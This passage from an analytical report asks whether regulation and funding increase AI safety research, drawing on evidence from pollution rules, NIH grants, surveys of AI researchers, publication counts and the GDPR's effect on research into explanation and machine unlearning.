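Governments have regulated pollution for much longer than AI. In 1991 the economist Michael Porter suggested that environmental rules could make a country's firms more competitive by prompting them to innovate. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), distinguish three versions of his idea. In the strong version, firms overlook profitable inventions until a rule makes them look, so regulation can pay for itself. In the weak version, rules lead firms to research cheaper ways to comply, but at the expense of something more valuable to them. In the narrow version, rules encourage innovation only if they set a result and leave the method open.

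The argument that regulation would create demand for safety research depends only on the weak version. If regulation also reduced other AI research, that would even help to raise safety's share of papers.

Jaffe and Palmer compared American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to around 1990, using an equation of this form:

log(R&D) = β₁ log(value added) + β₂ log(government R&D) + β₃ log(compliance spending in the previous year) + industry effect + year effect + error

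The industry effect removes lasting differences, such as drug companies always doing more research than furniture makers. The year effect removes anything that affected all industries at once, such as inflation or a change in tax law. The regression then measures whether an industry does more research than usual after its compliance costs have risen more than usual. β₃ is the percentage change in research spending that goes with a 1 per cent rise in compliance spending.

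The estimate of β₃ was positive and statistically significant, at about 0.15, so a doubling of compliance costs went with roughly 11 per cent more research spending. But there was little evidence of any relationship between compliance costs and patents. The firms seem to have spent more on research without inventing more.

Part of the explanation may be how the patent office assigns inventions to industries. If a chemical company pays an equipment maker to develop a better filter, the patent may count toward the equipment maker's industry. The total also includes patents unrelated to pollution. Jaffe and Palmer cite an earlier study by Lanjouw and Mody, who looked only at environmental patents in several countries and found that these did increase one to two years after compliance costs rose.

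Compliance spending is also an imperfect measure of how strict the rules are, because an industry that quickly invents a cheap solution will report low costs even under a strict rule. Jaffe and Palmer therefore presented their results as broad statistical patterns rather than as a test of Porter's idea.

### Cheaper scrubbers, then cleaner ones

*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) studies scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power stations, under two kinds of rule. From 1977, American law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the gas. Congress partly wanted to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal, whose jobs would have been at risk if power companies had bought cleaner coal instead.

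In 1990 Congress replaced this requirement with a market in pollution permits. From 1995, the dirtiest power plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they released, and could buy and sell permits. They could reduce their emissions in any way they liked.

Patents on controlling sulphur dioxide made up a larger share of all successful American patent applications before 1990 than after, although economists had predicted that a market would lead to more innovation. Popp then matched the patents to data on individual plants. He found that the patents from before 1990 only made scrubbers cheaper to run, while those from the 1990s also made them remove more pollution.

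The incentives explain the difference. Suppose a plant burns coal that would release 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide without a scrubber. A scrubber that removes 90 per cent leaves 10,000 tons, and one that removes 95 per cent leaves 5,000. The better scrubber earned the plant nothing under the 1977 rule, but under the permit system it would free 5,000 permits for the plant to sell.

The comparison covers only two periods, so other changes in the 1990s could have contributed. Still, it suggests that counting papers can be misleading. The 1977 rule produced more patents, but the later patents did more to clean the air. An AI law could likewise produce many papers on how to pass a required test cheaply.

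The permit system also gave plants an alternative to research. According to estimates that Popp cites, scrubbers accounted for 45 per cent of the reduction in emissions in 1995, and changing fuels, for example to low-sulphur coal, accounted for the other 55 per cent. Changing fuels was sensible, but it required no new technology. A rule that leaves the method open, even if it is the better policy, may therefore produce less research than one that forces everybody to use a difficult technology.

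### Other pollutants and other countries

The historian of technology Hounshell and his co-authors studied nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from coal plants, and found that in Japan, Germany and the United States, innovation in controlling these gases didn't occur until strict regulation was in place. This is the order that the argument for regulatory demand predicts, whereas with seat belts the innovation came first.

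*International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies* (Popp, 2004) found that countries that regulated later still innovated at home rather than simply importing the technology, even where foreign firms had already done a lot of work. Their power companies also bought equipment from domestic suppliers, though American inventors did build on earlier foreign patents for controlling nitrogen oxides. An AI law in one country could therefore lead to research there even if companies elsewhere had already solved much of the problem. Some of this research would probably adapt existing work to local requirements, but it would still count in a tally of papers.

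Cars are perhaps the best-known case. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 told carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 per cent within roughly five years, which existing technology couldn't do. The government postponed the final standards several times but kept tightening the interim ones, and most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. *Linking Induced Technological Change, and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) studied patents in the American car industry and concluded that strict standards had encouraged innovation.

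Prices can have a similar effect. Car companies tend to innovate more in clean technologies when fuel prices, including taxes, are higher. But companies that have innovated in dirty technologies in the past tend to keep doing so. If AI companies are similar, a company that already has a strong interpretability team would be more likely to respond to a law with interpretability research than one that has to build a team first.

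### When rules reduce innovation

Many French labour regulations apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below this threshold. A firm with 48 employees has less reason to develop a new product if success would mean hiring more people and taking on the extra regulations. The paper estimated that the rules reduced innovation across France by around 5 per cent.

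These rules had nothing to do with any technology, so they made growth more expensive without giving firms a reason to invent a better way of complying. An AI law could have the same effect if it mainly required reports and audits above a certain size. For example, the EU places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives a developer near that limit a reason to train a slightly smaller model.

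Rules on technology can also discourage research. Jaffe and Palmer describe a theoretical model in which regulators make the least efficient firms adopt new pollution technology once somebody has developed it. In this model, raising a tax on emissions reduces total research. They also cite a 1978 argument that a firm may avoid inventing a better pollution control if it expects regulators to respond by tightening the standard. Popp calls this the ratchet effect, though he doesn't test it. The effect closely resembles the fear about interpretability that Delaney and colleagues describe.

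### What made some rules produce research

*When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a review by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 12 conditions that influence whether environmental rules lead to innovation. It doesn't claim that a rule needs all 12, and it finds no simple prescription in the literature. In the cases above, three things seem to have mattered most.

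The rules on scrubbers and cars set targets that an inspector could check by measuring emissions at a chimney or exhaust pipe. Engineers therefore knew what to aim for, and it was harder for a company to comply with documents alone.

The targets also differed in how far they went beyond current practice. Existing engines could not meet the car standards, so carmakers needed a new technology. Plants could already meet the 1977 scrubber rule, but at considerable expense, and the rule led to research on reducing that expense. A rule can therefore lead to research even when existing methods are good enough, if those methods are expensive. In AI, a law requiring thorough testing by human experts might encourage companies to automate the tests.

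Regulators may drop a target if it is too strict to meet. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI required output to be "true and accurate". The government dropped this requirement from the final version, probably because no existing system could comply, according to a commentary that Delaney and colleagues cite. Developers therefore never had to find out how close their systems could come to meeting it.

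Finally, companies had to believe that the rule would take effect. The car standards kept some credibility through the postponements because carmakers still had to meet interim limits. The EU's high-risk requirements for AI have no interim stage, so a company that expects another delay can reasonably put off the research.

The evidence for these conditions comes from a handful of cases, and economists may have chosen to study some of them because they led to inventions. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that the research will be useful. The 1977 rule, for example, had a measurable target but gave companies no reason to go beyond 90 per cent.

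### Why AI is harder to regulate this way

Interpretability has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike sulphur dioxide emissions, which are measured in tons. Suppose a law required developers to explain 90 per cent of what a model does. A company might show that its explanation accounts for 90 per cent of the activity in one part of the network, or predicts 90 per cent of the model's answers to ordinary questions. Neither result would rule out a dangerous response to one rare prompt. Companies would choose whichever measure suited their existing methods, and regulators would have no good basis for objecting.

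Robustness is easier to measure, but only against particular attacks. A chatbot that resists 90 per cent of known jailbreaks may do much worse once people have had a month to find new ones, whereas a scrubber that removes 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide will probably remove about as much next year. Regulators would have to keep updating the chatbot test, and companies would see each update as the ratchet that discourages research.

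Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a metered emission. Gan notes that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. A government could therefore limit the total computing power used or require companies to report it. But measuring computing power can't show whether it was used for safety research or capability research.

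Inventors have to describe an invention publicly to patent it, so economists could count the inventions that pollution rules produced. AI companies, however, can keep their methods secret. They often have a good reason to do this with robustness research, because publishing a defence helps attackers get around it. Delaney and colleagues think that robustness research is especially likely to go unpublished. A strict law on robustness could therefore lead companies to do a great deal of research that isn't counted in the safety share.

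## What makes researchers change topic

Funding for safety research raises safety's share of AI research only if researchers who publish accept it and work on safety instead of something else. The best evidence on whether they would comes from medicine, where a large public funder regularly offers scientists money to work on topics it chooses.

### The price of moving a medical researcher

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often funds projects whose topics scientists choose themselves. It also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a narrow topic such as opioid abuse therapy or brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something new.

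He first needed to know how far each topic was from what each scientist already did. For this he used an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents, *a* and *b*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) ÷ √*f*(*j*)

Here *f*(*j*) is how common topic *j* is in the whole literature, and λ(*j*, *x*) increases with how often the topic comes up in document *x*. Two papers that often mention the Zika virus therefore score as much more similar than two papers that often mention cells.

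Myers then modelled the decision to apply. In simplified form, a scientist applies if this is positive:

expected payoff = value of competing (money on offer, number of competitors, similarity) − cost of applying (similarity)

He could observe how much money was on offer, how similar each scientist's work was to the topic, and who applied. If, for example, scientists further from a topic are as likely to apply for $4 million as closer scientists are to apply for $1 million, then the extra $3 million is the amount needed to make up for the difference in distance.

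A scientist would change direction by one standard deviation only for a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more per year, according to the abstract of an early version of Myers's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small change. For virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, both in the same species, according to Myers's appendix.

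Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 per cent change in topic. Changes of that size are common, but $4 million is much more than the NIH gives under any of its usual grants. Most scientists who respond to a request for applications are therefore people whose work already fits it. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top one per cent for similarity to the request raises a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile does, and the amount of money on offer matters far less.

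The grants affected what the winners worked on. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of NIH budget limits unrelated to the proposals. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

These figures include the cost of the research itself, so they overstate what it takes just to get someone to switch. Myers found that the requests attracted scientists who were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. NIH staff also told him that they use requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds. Some of the money may therefore compensate scientists for working on topics they find unappealing, and a fashionable topic might cost less.

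A Swedish study casts some doubt on whether winning a grant makes researchers change topic. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, examined 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They measured how similar each applicant's papers were to the text of the call, before and after it, and did the same for comparable scientists who hadn't applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants, but winners moved no faster than rejected applicants.

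Mancuso and Broström had expected that applying would itself affect people's research, since writing a proposal gives them ideas and collaborators. This may be right, but scientists who were already moving towards a topic are also more likely to apply for money to study it. If that is the main reason, the calls changed very little. Mancuso and Broström's result also differs from Myers's finding that winners moved closer to the topic than losers. It's hard to say why, because the two studies cover different countries and funders and use different methods.

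### Whether switching is cheaper in machine learning

Changing topic in medicine is expensive partly because of laboratory equipment. Myers notes that single pieces routinely cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who switches from improving language models' algebra to studying why they flatter their users can keep the same computers and software, and often the same model. Machine-learning projects are also short, so a student who tries a new topic and hates it may lose only a few months.

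Many skills carry over, too. Someone who has spent years making images that fool classifiers knows a lot that is useful for attacking a chatbot. Switching therefore probably costs less in machine learning than in medicine, but there doesn't seem to be an estimate like Myers's to confirm it.

Getting machine-learning researchers to switch to safety may not be cheap. Myers mentions specialised knowledge and scientists' own preferences as obstacles to changing topic, and both are common in machine learning. Some safety research needs access to the largest models, which can be harder for a university to get than a microscope. Machine-learning researchers can also earn a great deal in industry, so they might turn down a grant that a virologist would accept.

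Researchers who switch also tend to do less influential work. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and found that the further authors moved from their earlier field, the less impact their new work had. Researchers who made large moves also had more difficulty getting published, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Papers on COVID-19 were a partial exception. They generally had more impact because so many people needed the information, but those by authors from more distant fields still had much less impact than those by authors from closer ones. Strong demand can evidently make a switch worthwhile without removing the penalty.

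The safety share can also rise without anyone switching, because a doctoral student choosing a first topic has no earlier one to give up. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 5,630 more papers in 2025 than in 2023, including 643 more on safety. If newcomers had written all the additional papers, and 11 per cent of those papers had been on safety, the share would have risen just as much without any established researcher changing topic. Established researchers must have written many of the additional papers, but Myers's price clearly does not apply to every new safety paper.

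Relabelling existing work takes even less effort, since a researcher who already works on making models follow instructions only has to call that work "alignment" in the next abstract.

### What AI researchers say

Most AI researchers say they want more safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of the 1,329 who were asked whether society should prioritise safety research more or less than it does now, 70 per cent said more. The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and gave interpretability, formal verification and policy research as examples.

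Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 57 per cent thought it was harder. Researchers who think the problem is harder but no more valuable to work on have a good reason to leave it to others.

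A larger survey was published in March 2026, although its answers date from June and July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wrote to authors of AI preprints and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked people to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted the answers into categories:

| Main worry | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
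| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Models that nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to what they see as the safety field's focus on speculative, long-term risks. It does suggest that few researchers think of these risks first, but it doesn't mean that the other 97 per cent dismiss them. Someone who puts a 5 per cent chance on human extinction, the median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey, could still name deepfakes as the main worry because deepfakes are already here.

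O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the earlier survey for treating AI researchers as forecasters and asking them for probabilities of extinction. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the 70 per cent figure, which comes from a question that didn't ask for a forecast. The low response rates of both surveys (15 per cent for Grace and colleagues, about 8 per cent for O'Donovan and colleagues) are a better reason for caution, because people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

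Neither survey is good evidence about what researchers would do, because an AI researcher can want more safety research without being willing to switch to it. Even one who would like to switch may have a supervisor who doesn't want them to, or may need only two more papers on their current topic to get a permanent job.

The change over time also suggests that opinion isn't the main reason researchers change topic. Grace and colleagues found that support for prioritising safety increased only slightly between 2022 and autumn 2023. Safety's share at the leading conferences then nearly tripled in a year.

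On the other hand, a few people acting on their opinions would make a difference. If one in twenty of the 70 per cent switched to safety and published at the usual rate, they would add about 3.5 percentage points to the share, more than twice what it was in 2023.

### The timing of the rise

Authors submit their papers months before a conference, so a law or event can only affect the papers whose deadlines come after it. The deadlines for the 2024 conferences, for example, fell between September 2023 and May 2024. Here is the Tracker's series set against events, with each event in the first round of submissions that it could have affected:

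| Conference year | Submission deadlines | New events | Safety share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2021 to May 2022 | European Commission's proposal for the AI Act (April 2021) | 1.4 |
| 2023 | September 2022 to May 2023 | ChatGPT (November 2022); Meta's LLaMA models (February 2023); open letter calling for a pause in AI development (March 2023) | 1.6 |
| 2024 | September 2023 to May 2024 | Public statement on extinction risk (May 2023); Llama 2 (July 2023); US executive order (October 2023); Bletchley Park summit (November 2023); political agreement on the AI Act (December 2023) | 2.7 |
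| 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | AI Act enters into force (August 2024); repeal of the US executive order (January 2025) | 1.5 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | September 2025 to January 2026 | AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply (August 2025) | 1.4 |

The 2024 count includes only papers submitted before the AI Act entered into force, and a full year before its duties for general-purpose models applied. The share kept rising afterwards, but proportionally more slowly, so the Act's duties can't have caused the largest jump.

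Anticipation of the law, which supporters of the regulatory argument could cite, doesn't seem to explain why most researchers moved to safety only after ChatGPT. It is a plausible motive, since companies often prepare for a law before it applies, and a doctoral student has to choose a topic that will still matter in four years. But the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and the number of safety papers in the Tracker rose only from 31 that year to 48 the next.

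Researchers might have been waiting for the rules on general-purpose models, which weren't in the original proposal. Lawmakers worked out these rules largely in 2023, when chatbots were getting wide attention. But if so, ChatGPT probably led to both the rules and the research, and the research might have grown just as fast if the rules hadn't passed.

The Tracker is also a poor test of whether people anticipated the Act's high-risk requirements, because its definition of safety covers frontier systems and those requirements mostly concern other systems. ETO's broader count is a better test and shows no obvious European effect. Safety's share grew only slightly faster in Germany than in the United Kingdom, which had left the EU, and faster still in China and India. This comparison can't rule out a small effect, because companies outside the EU also have to comply if they want to sell there.

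The American executive order of October 2023 has better timing, and its rule on sharing test results could have encouraged research on testing. However, the deadline for ICLR 2024 was a month before the order. If the safety share at ICLR had already jumped that year, neither the order nor the Bletchley summit could be the main cause. The Tracker describes the safety shares at the three conferences as similar but does not confirm this for 2024 in particular, so the ICLR share for that year should be checked. The share also kept rising after the order's repeal.

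### Which causes fit the papers

Since so much happened in 2023, dates alone can't separate the other possible causes. But each of them should have led different people to write different papers:

| Possible cause | What should have grown most | Who should have written it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and its competitors | Jailbreaks, red-teaming and training models to behave | Machine-learning researchers of all kinds |
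| Openly available models | Work that needs a model's weights, especially interpretability | University researchers |
| Statements and summits about extreme risks | Loss of control, deception and dangerous capabilities | People new to safety |
| Philanthropic and government grants | Whatever the funders prefer | Safety organisations and grant holders |
| High-risk requirements of the AI Act | Robustness and explanations for hiring, credit and medicine | Companies selling in Europe and their academic partners |
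| General-purpose duties of the AI Act | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | The largest developers and outside evaluators |

The release of ChatGPT is the explanation that best fits the evidence. In Silva and Oduro's count, papers on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from about 6 in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. A jailbreak study needs a model that normally refuses some requests, and few researchers had access to one before ChatGPT. Afterwards, anyone with an internet connection could find a new way to get past a well-known model's refusals and write a paper about it. The topic would have attracted even researchers with no interest in catastrophic risk, because it was new, cheap to study and likely to be cited.

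Openly available models probably helped. They let academics attack a model without asking the company that made it, and most interpretability research would be impossible without them. The combined number of interpretability and monitoring papers grew from about 19 to about 420 over the same period, though the number of safety papers as a whole grew even faster.

Warnings about extinction explain the new research less well. If they had directly inspired most of it, there should be much more work on deception, control and dangerous capabilities than the hundred or so papers the Tracker found in eight years. But people don't always respond to a warning by studying exactly what it warns about. A student frightened by the 2023 statement might have joined the nearest group working on jailbreaks because it had an opening.

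Grants can explain some of the safety papers but probably not most, because most recent ones have no confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. Even Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of only about 5 per cent of all the Tracker's safety papers. Acknowledgements can understate the effect of grants, since a funder may have paid for early papers that later work built on. If the Swedish result also applies to AI, some applicants whom funders rejected will also have moved towards safety, without a grant to acknowledge.

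The AI Act is the weakest explanation for the jump. Its requirements for high-risk systems mostly call for research that the frontier counts exclude, and its duties for general-purpose models came too late to have caused the jump. Those duties may yet increase the number of papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, but one round of submissions is too little evidence to tell.

The series has only eight points, and several of the causes probably reinforced one another, so none of this is proof. But it supports a version of the fourth premise, because thousands of researchers evidently can change what they work on within a year or two when a nearby topic suddenly gets more attention. In this case, the attention seems to have come mainly from a product rather than a law or a grant.

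### Public grants for safety research

Governments have also started paying for safety research directly. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British government announced up to £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, meaning how society can withstand the harms that AI might cause. In July 2025, its AI Security Institute and several partners launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for alignment research and up to £1 million for each project. The US National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Since 2022, the European Union has funded the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of research groups, through its general research programme, Horizon Europe.

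The British grants came too late to explain the jump in 2024. All these sums are also small next to the roughly $550 million that the main philanthropic funders gave for AI safety in 2025, and small by Myers's standards. The Alignment Project's £15 million was worth about $20 million, which by his figures would get five medical researchers to change topic by 30 per cent. Its largest grants are worth about a third of what one such researcher would expect.

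The programme could still be worthwhile if machine-learning researchers would change topic for much less money, or if it mostly funds people already close to alignment, though it would then help them do more work without bringing many new people into the field. The NIH results suggest that some of the researchers it attracts would return to their old topics within about five years. A legal requirement does not expire as a grant does, so if it created demand for research, that demand could last longer.

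## European data protection law and research on explanation and unlearning

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Researchers have therefore had much longer to respond to it than to any AI law, so there has been time to see how much research followed and whether it was useful. The GDPR regulates personal data rather than AI, but two of its provisions create difficulties for machine learning. Article 22 limits the decisions that an organisation can leave entirely to a computer, and many people think it entitles those affected to an explanation. Article 17 lets people have their data deleted, which is difficult once a company has trained a model on the data.

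Companies had good reason to take the law seriously, because regulators can fine them up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*). The law also covers companies outside the EU that process EU residents' data, so an American bank or search engine might need new methods too.

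### Whether there is a right to an explanation

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

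Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, says people should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision, but recitals aren't binding. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" but don't specify how much information is meaningful.

Lawyers have argued for years about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. Some point out that lawmakers left explanations out of the binding text, while others reply that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *The explanation dialogues* and mention that France and Hungary have put an explicit right to an explanation into national law.

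Even if the right exists, it may not require much. European data protection authorities advised organisations to find simple ways of telling people the reasons for a decision, and said this needn't involve a complex explanation of the algorithm. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this advice left much unclear. An organisation could also avoid Article 22 without doing any research, by paying an employee to make the decision, as long as the employee does more than approve whatever the computer recommends.

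### The growth of explanation research

Goodman and Flaxman expected the GDPR to create a "pressing need" for new algorithms, and saw this as an opportunity for computer scientists. They thought neural networks were perhaps the hardest models to explain. They argued that an adequate explanation should at least tell people how the inputs relate to the prediction, and recommended work on measuring each input's influence without examining the model's internal workings. Several of the most popular explanation methods now do roughly this.

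They also expected the law to create work on discrimination, because Recital 71 calls for measures against it. In a simulation, they gave every borrower a 95 per cent chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved a loan only if it was confident that the chance was above 90 per cent. When non-white people made up less than 30 per cent of the 500 borrowers in the data, the lender had too little information about them to be confident, so it turned them all down. Deleting race-related variables from the data wouldn't fix this.

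Explanation research grew, but the GDPR probably wasn't the main reason. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 papers and found only sporadic work in the 1970s and 1980s, and a recognised field after 2010. They attribute the recent growth mainly to the popularity of machine learning, especially deep learning, whose models are accurate but very hard to interpret, and mention the GDPR as a further motive. Their sample came from the first ten pages of Google Scholar results and the references in those papers, so it can't show exactly when growth sped up.

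AI research in general was also growing faster. At 13 leading conferences, the number of papers rose more steeply after 2015 in all five subfields that *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) examined. Robustness is a better comparison, because the GDPR has no equivalent of Article 22 for it. In Toner and Acharya's clusters, research on robustness and interpretability both grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. Interest in deep learning could therefore have produced most of the growth in interpretability research without the GDPR.

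The regional pattern is more consistent with an effect of the GDPR. Toner and Acharya found that robustness research grew rapidly in the United States and China, while in the EU it grew at almost the same rate as in their "rest of world" category. In interpretability research, the EU was a close second to the United States, and China was far behind. They offered the GDPR only as "one possible reason" for the difference.

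The EU's second place isn't remarkable in itself, since its present 27 members already accounted for 29.5 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2000, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). That share doesn't explain why the EU did relatively better in interpretability than in robustness. If European researchers were already stronger in interpretability before 2016, the GDPR can't be the reason.

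DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. Its funding can explain some of the growth in this research without any legal requirement. The programme also makes comparisons between the United States and the EU less informative, because American grants could have hidden an effect of European law.

The GDPR's influence is easiest to see in the kind of explanation some researchers worked on. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that people mainly need explanations to understand, contest or change a decision, and that counterfactual explanations could serve those purposes. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have given her the loan if she had earned 10,000 euros more. The bank can give this explanation without disclosing its model or understanding what happens inside it.

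### Studies with a comparison group

A rise in papers after 2016 doesn't show what researchers would have done without the GDPR. A better method is to compare a group that the law affected strongly with a group that it affected less:

estimated effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose affected firms went from 100 to 130 patents a year, while other firms went from 100 to 120. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 10 extra patents a year. This estimate is correct only if patenting would have grown equally in both groups without the law.

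*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) made such a comparison using AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. It divided AI technologies into data-intensive and data-saving ones. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones, mostly because of firms based in the EU. This is the best evidence that the law redirected AI research at all, but total AI patenting in the EU seems to have fallen.

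A student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), instead found no statistically significant effect on the number of AI patents or the shift towards data-saving technology. It compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel. Five countries may be too few to detect a moderate effect, and Canadian and Israeli companies that sell in Europe also have to follow the GDPR.

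In a master's thesis on the GDPR and AI innovation in the EU, Desmet (2025) notes that earlier studies had contradictory findings. Dau found less AI innovation in countries with laws like the GDPR, according to Northeastern Global News. His patent data end in 2019, soon after the GDPR began to apply.

These studies mostly examine whether privacy law reduced AI innovation overall, not whether it led to research on compliance. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* comes closer to the second question. It reports a marked rise in patenting by information technology companies in response to the GDPR, including patents for a tool for managing consent and a way of honouring deletion requests on a blockchain. Companies seem to have invented things to comply, but neither example is AI safety research.

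None of these studies counts papers on explanation or unlearning, so the GDPR's effect on those fields has to be judged from dates, stated motives and regional patterns, which are weaker evidence than counts.

### What it takes to delete someone from a model

Article 17 gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have an organisation delete their personal data. A company can easily delete a customer's row from a database, but if it has trained a model on that row, the row's influence isn't stored in any single place in the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that lawyers are still debating whether the company has to remove this influence too. Machine-learning researchers often assume that it does.

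The surest way to remove a customer's data is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This could be very expensive for a large model, and another customer might ask for deletion the next week.

Some methods reduce the computation needed to delete data by organising the training differently. A company could divide its data into 20 equal parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their outputs by vote. To delete one customer's data, it would only have to retrain the model trained on her data, using about 5 per cent of the full dataset. The deletion is exact, but the company has to plan for it before training, and the smaller models may be less accurate.

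Other methods adjust the existing model to make it resemble one that never saw the data. Training involves chance, so researchers compare the probabilities of ending up with different models. In one common definition, for every set of possible models *S*,

P(adjusted model is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *S*)

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0, nobody could tell the adjusted model from a retrained one. If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11 per cent likelier under one method than under the other. Proving such a guarantee requires mathematical assumptions that large neural networks usually don't satisfy, and researchers developed nearly all of these methods for simpler models.

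A strict reading of Article 17 calls for new methods, whereas organisations can arguably satisfy the right to an explanation with a few sentences. Article 17 should therefore be among the strongest cases for the argument that regulation creates demand for research.

### What the unlearning counts support

Bogen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers on unlearning or "model forgetting". By 4 December 2024, they had found 810:

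| Count | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 20 papers from before 2016 | The field was tiny when the EU adopted the GDPR |
| 3 papers in 2017 | The adoption of the law didn't set off an immediate rush |
| 106 abstracts mentioning the GDPR or the right to be forgotten | The law gave at least some researchers a reason, or a justification, for their work |
| All 106 of them from 2020 or later | Any response on this measure came at least a year and a half after the law applied |
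| 428 papers in 2024, compared with 382 in all earlier years | Something besides the law probably caused most of the recent growth |

Research on unlearning began before the GDPR, so the first count doesn't mean that the law inspired the idea. A 2001 paper studied the problem under the name "decremental learning", and Cao and Yang published a paper on "machine unlearning" in 2015, a year before the EU adopted the law. But lawmakers had been discussing a right to be forgotten for several years by then, so the debate may have influenced even the 2015 paper.

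The 106 abstracts make up 13.4 per cent of the 790 papers from 2016 onwards. (Bogen and colleagues give 13.1 per cent, which is the share of all 810 papers.) The 13.4 per cent is a lower bound on the share of papers that refer to the law, since authors may mention it only in the main text. The share of papers written because of the law could be smaller, since a researcher who likes the mathematics of unlearning might mention the GDPR in an abstract to make the work sound more useful.

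The timing suggests that chatbots and image generators mattered more to unlearning research in 2024 than the GDPR. They gave people new things to remove from models, such as copyrighted characters and instructions for making weapons, and Bogen and colleagues describe how the field's aims widened to include them. The GDPR could still have helped establish the field before these topics enlarged it. It could also have had a delayed effect, if large language models made researchers worry more about personal data.

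The count is nearly two years old. If researchers had kept up the 2024 pace, the total would have reached about 1,650 by early October 2026. This extrapolation would be too low if the field kept accelerating.

Even if the GDPR had caused all 790 papers, they would have had little effect on the safety share, because they are equivalent to about 0.04 per cent of the roughly 1.84 million AI papers that ETO's figures imply for 2019 to 2024. A law can make a small field many times larger without noticeably changing the total.

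### Explanations that the bank gets to choose

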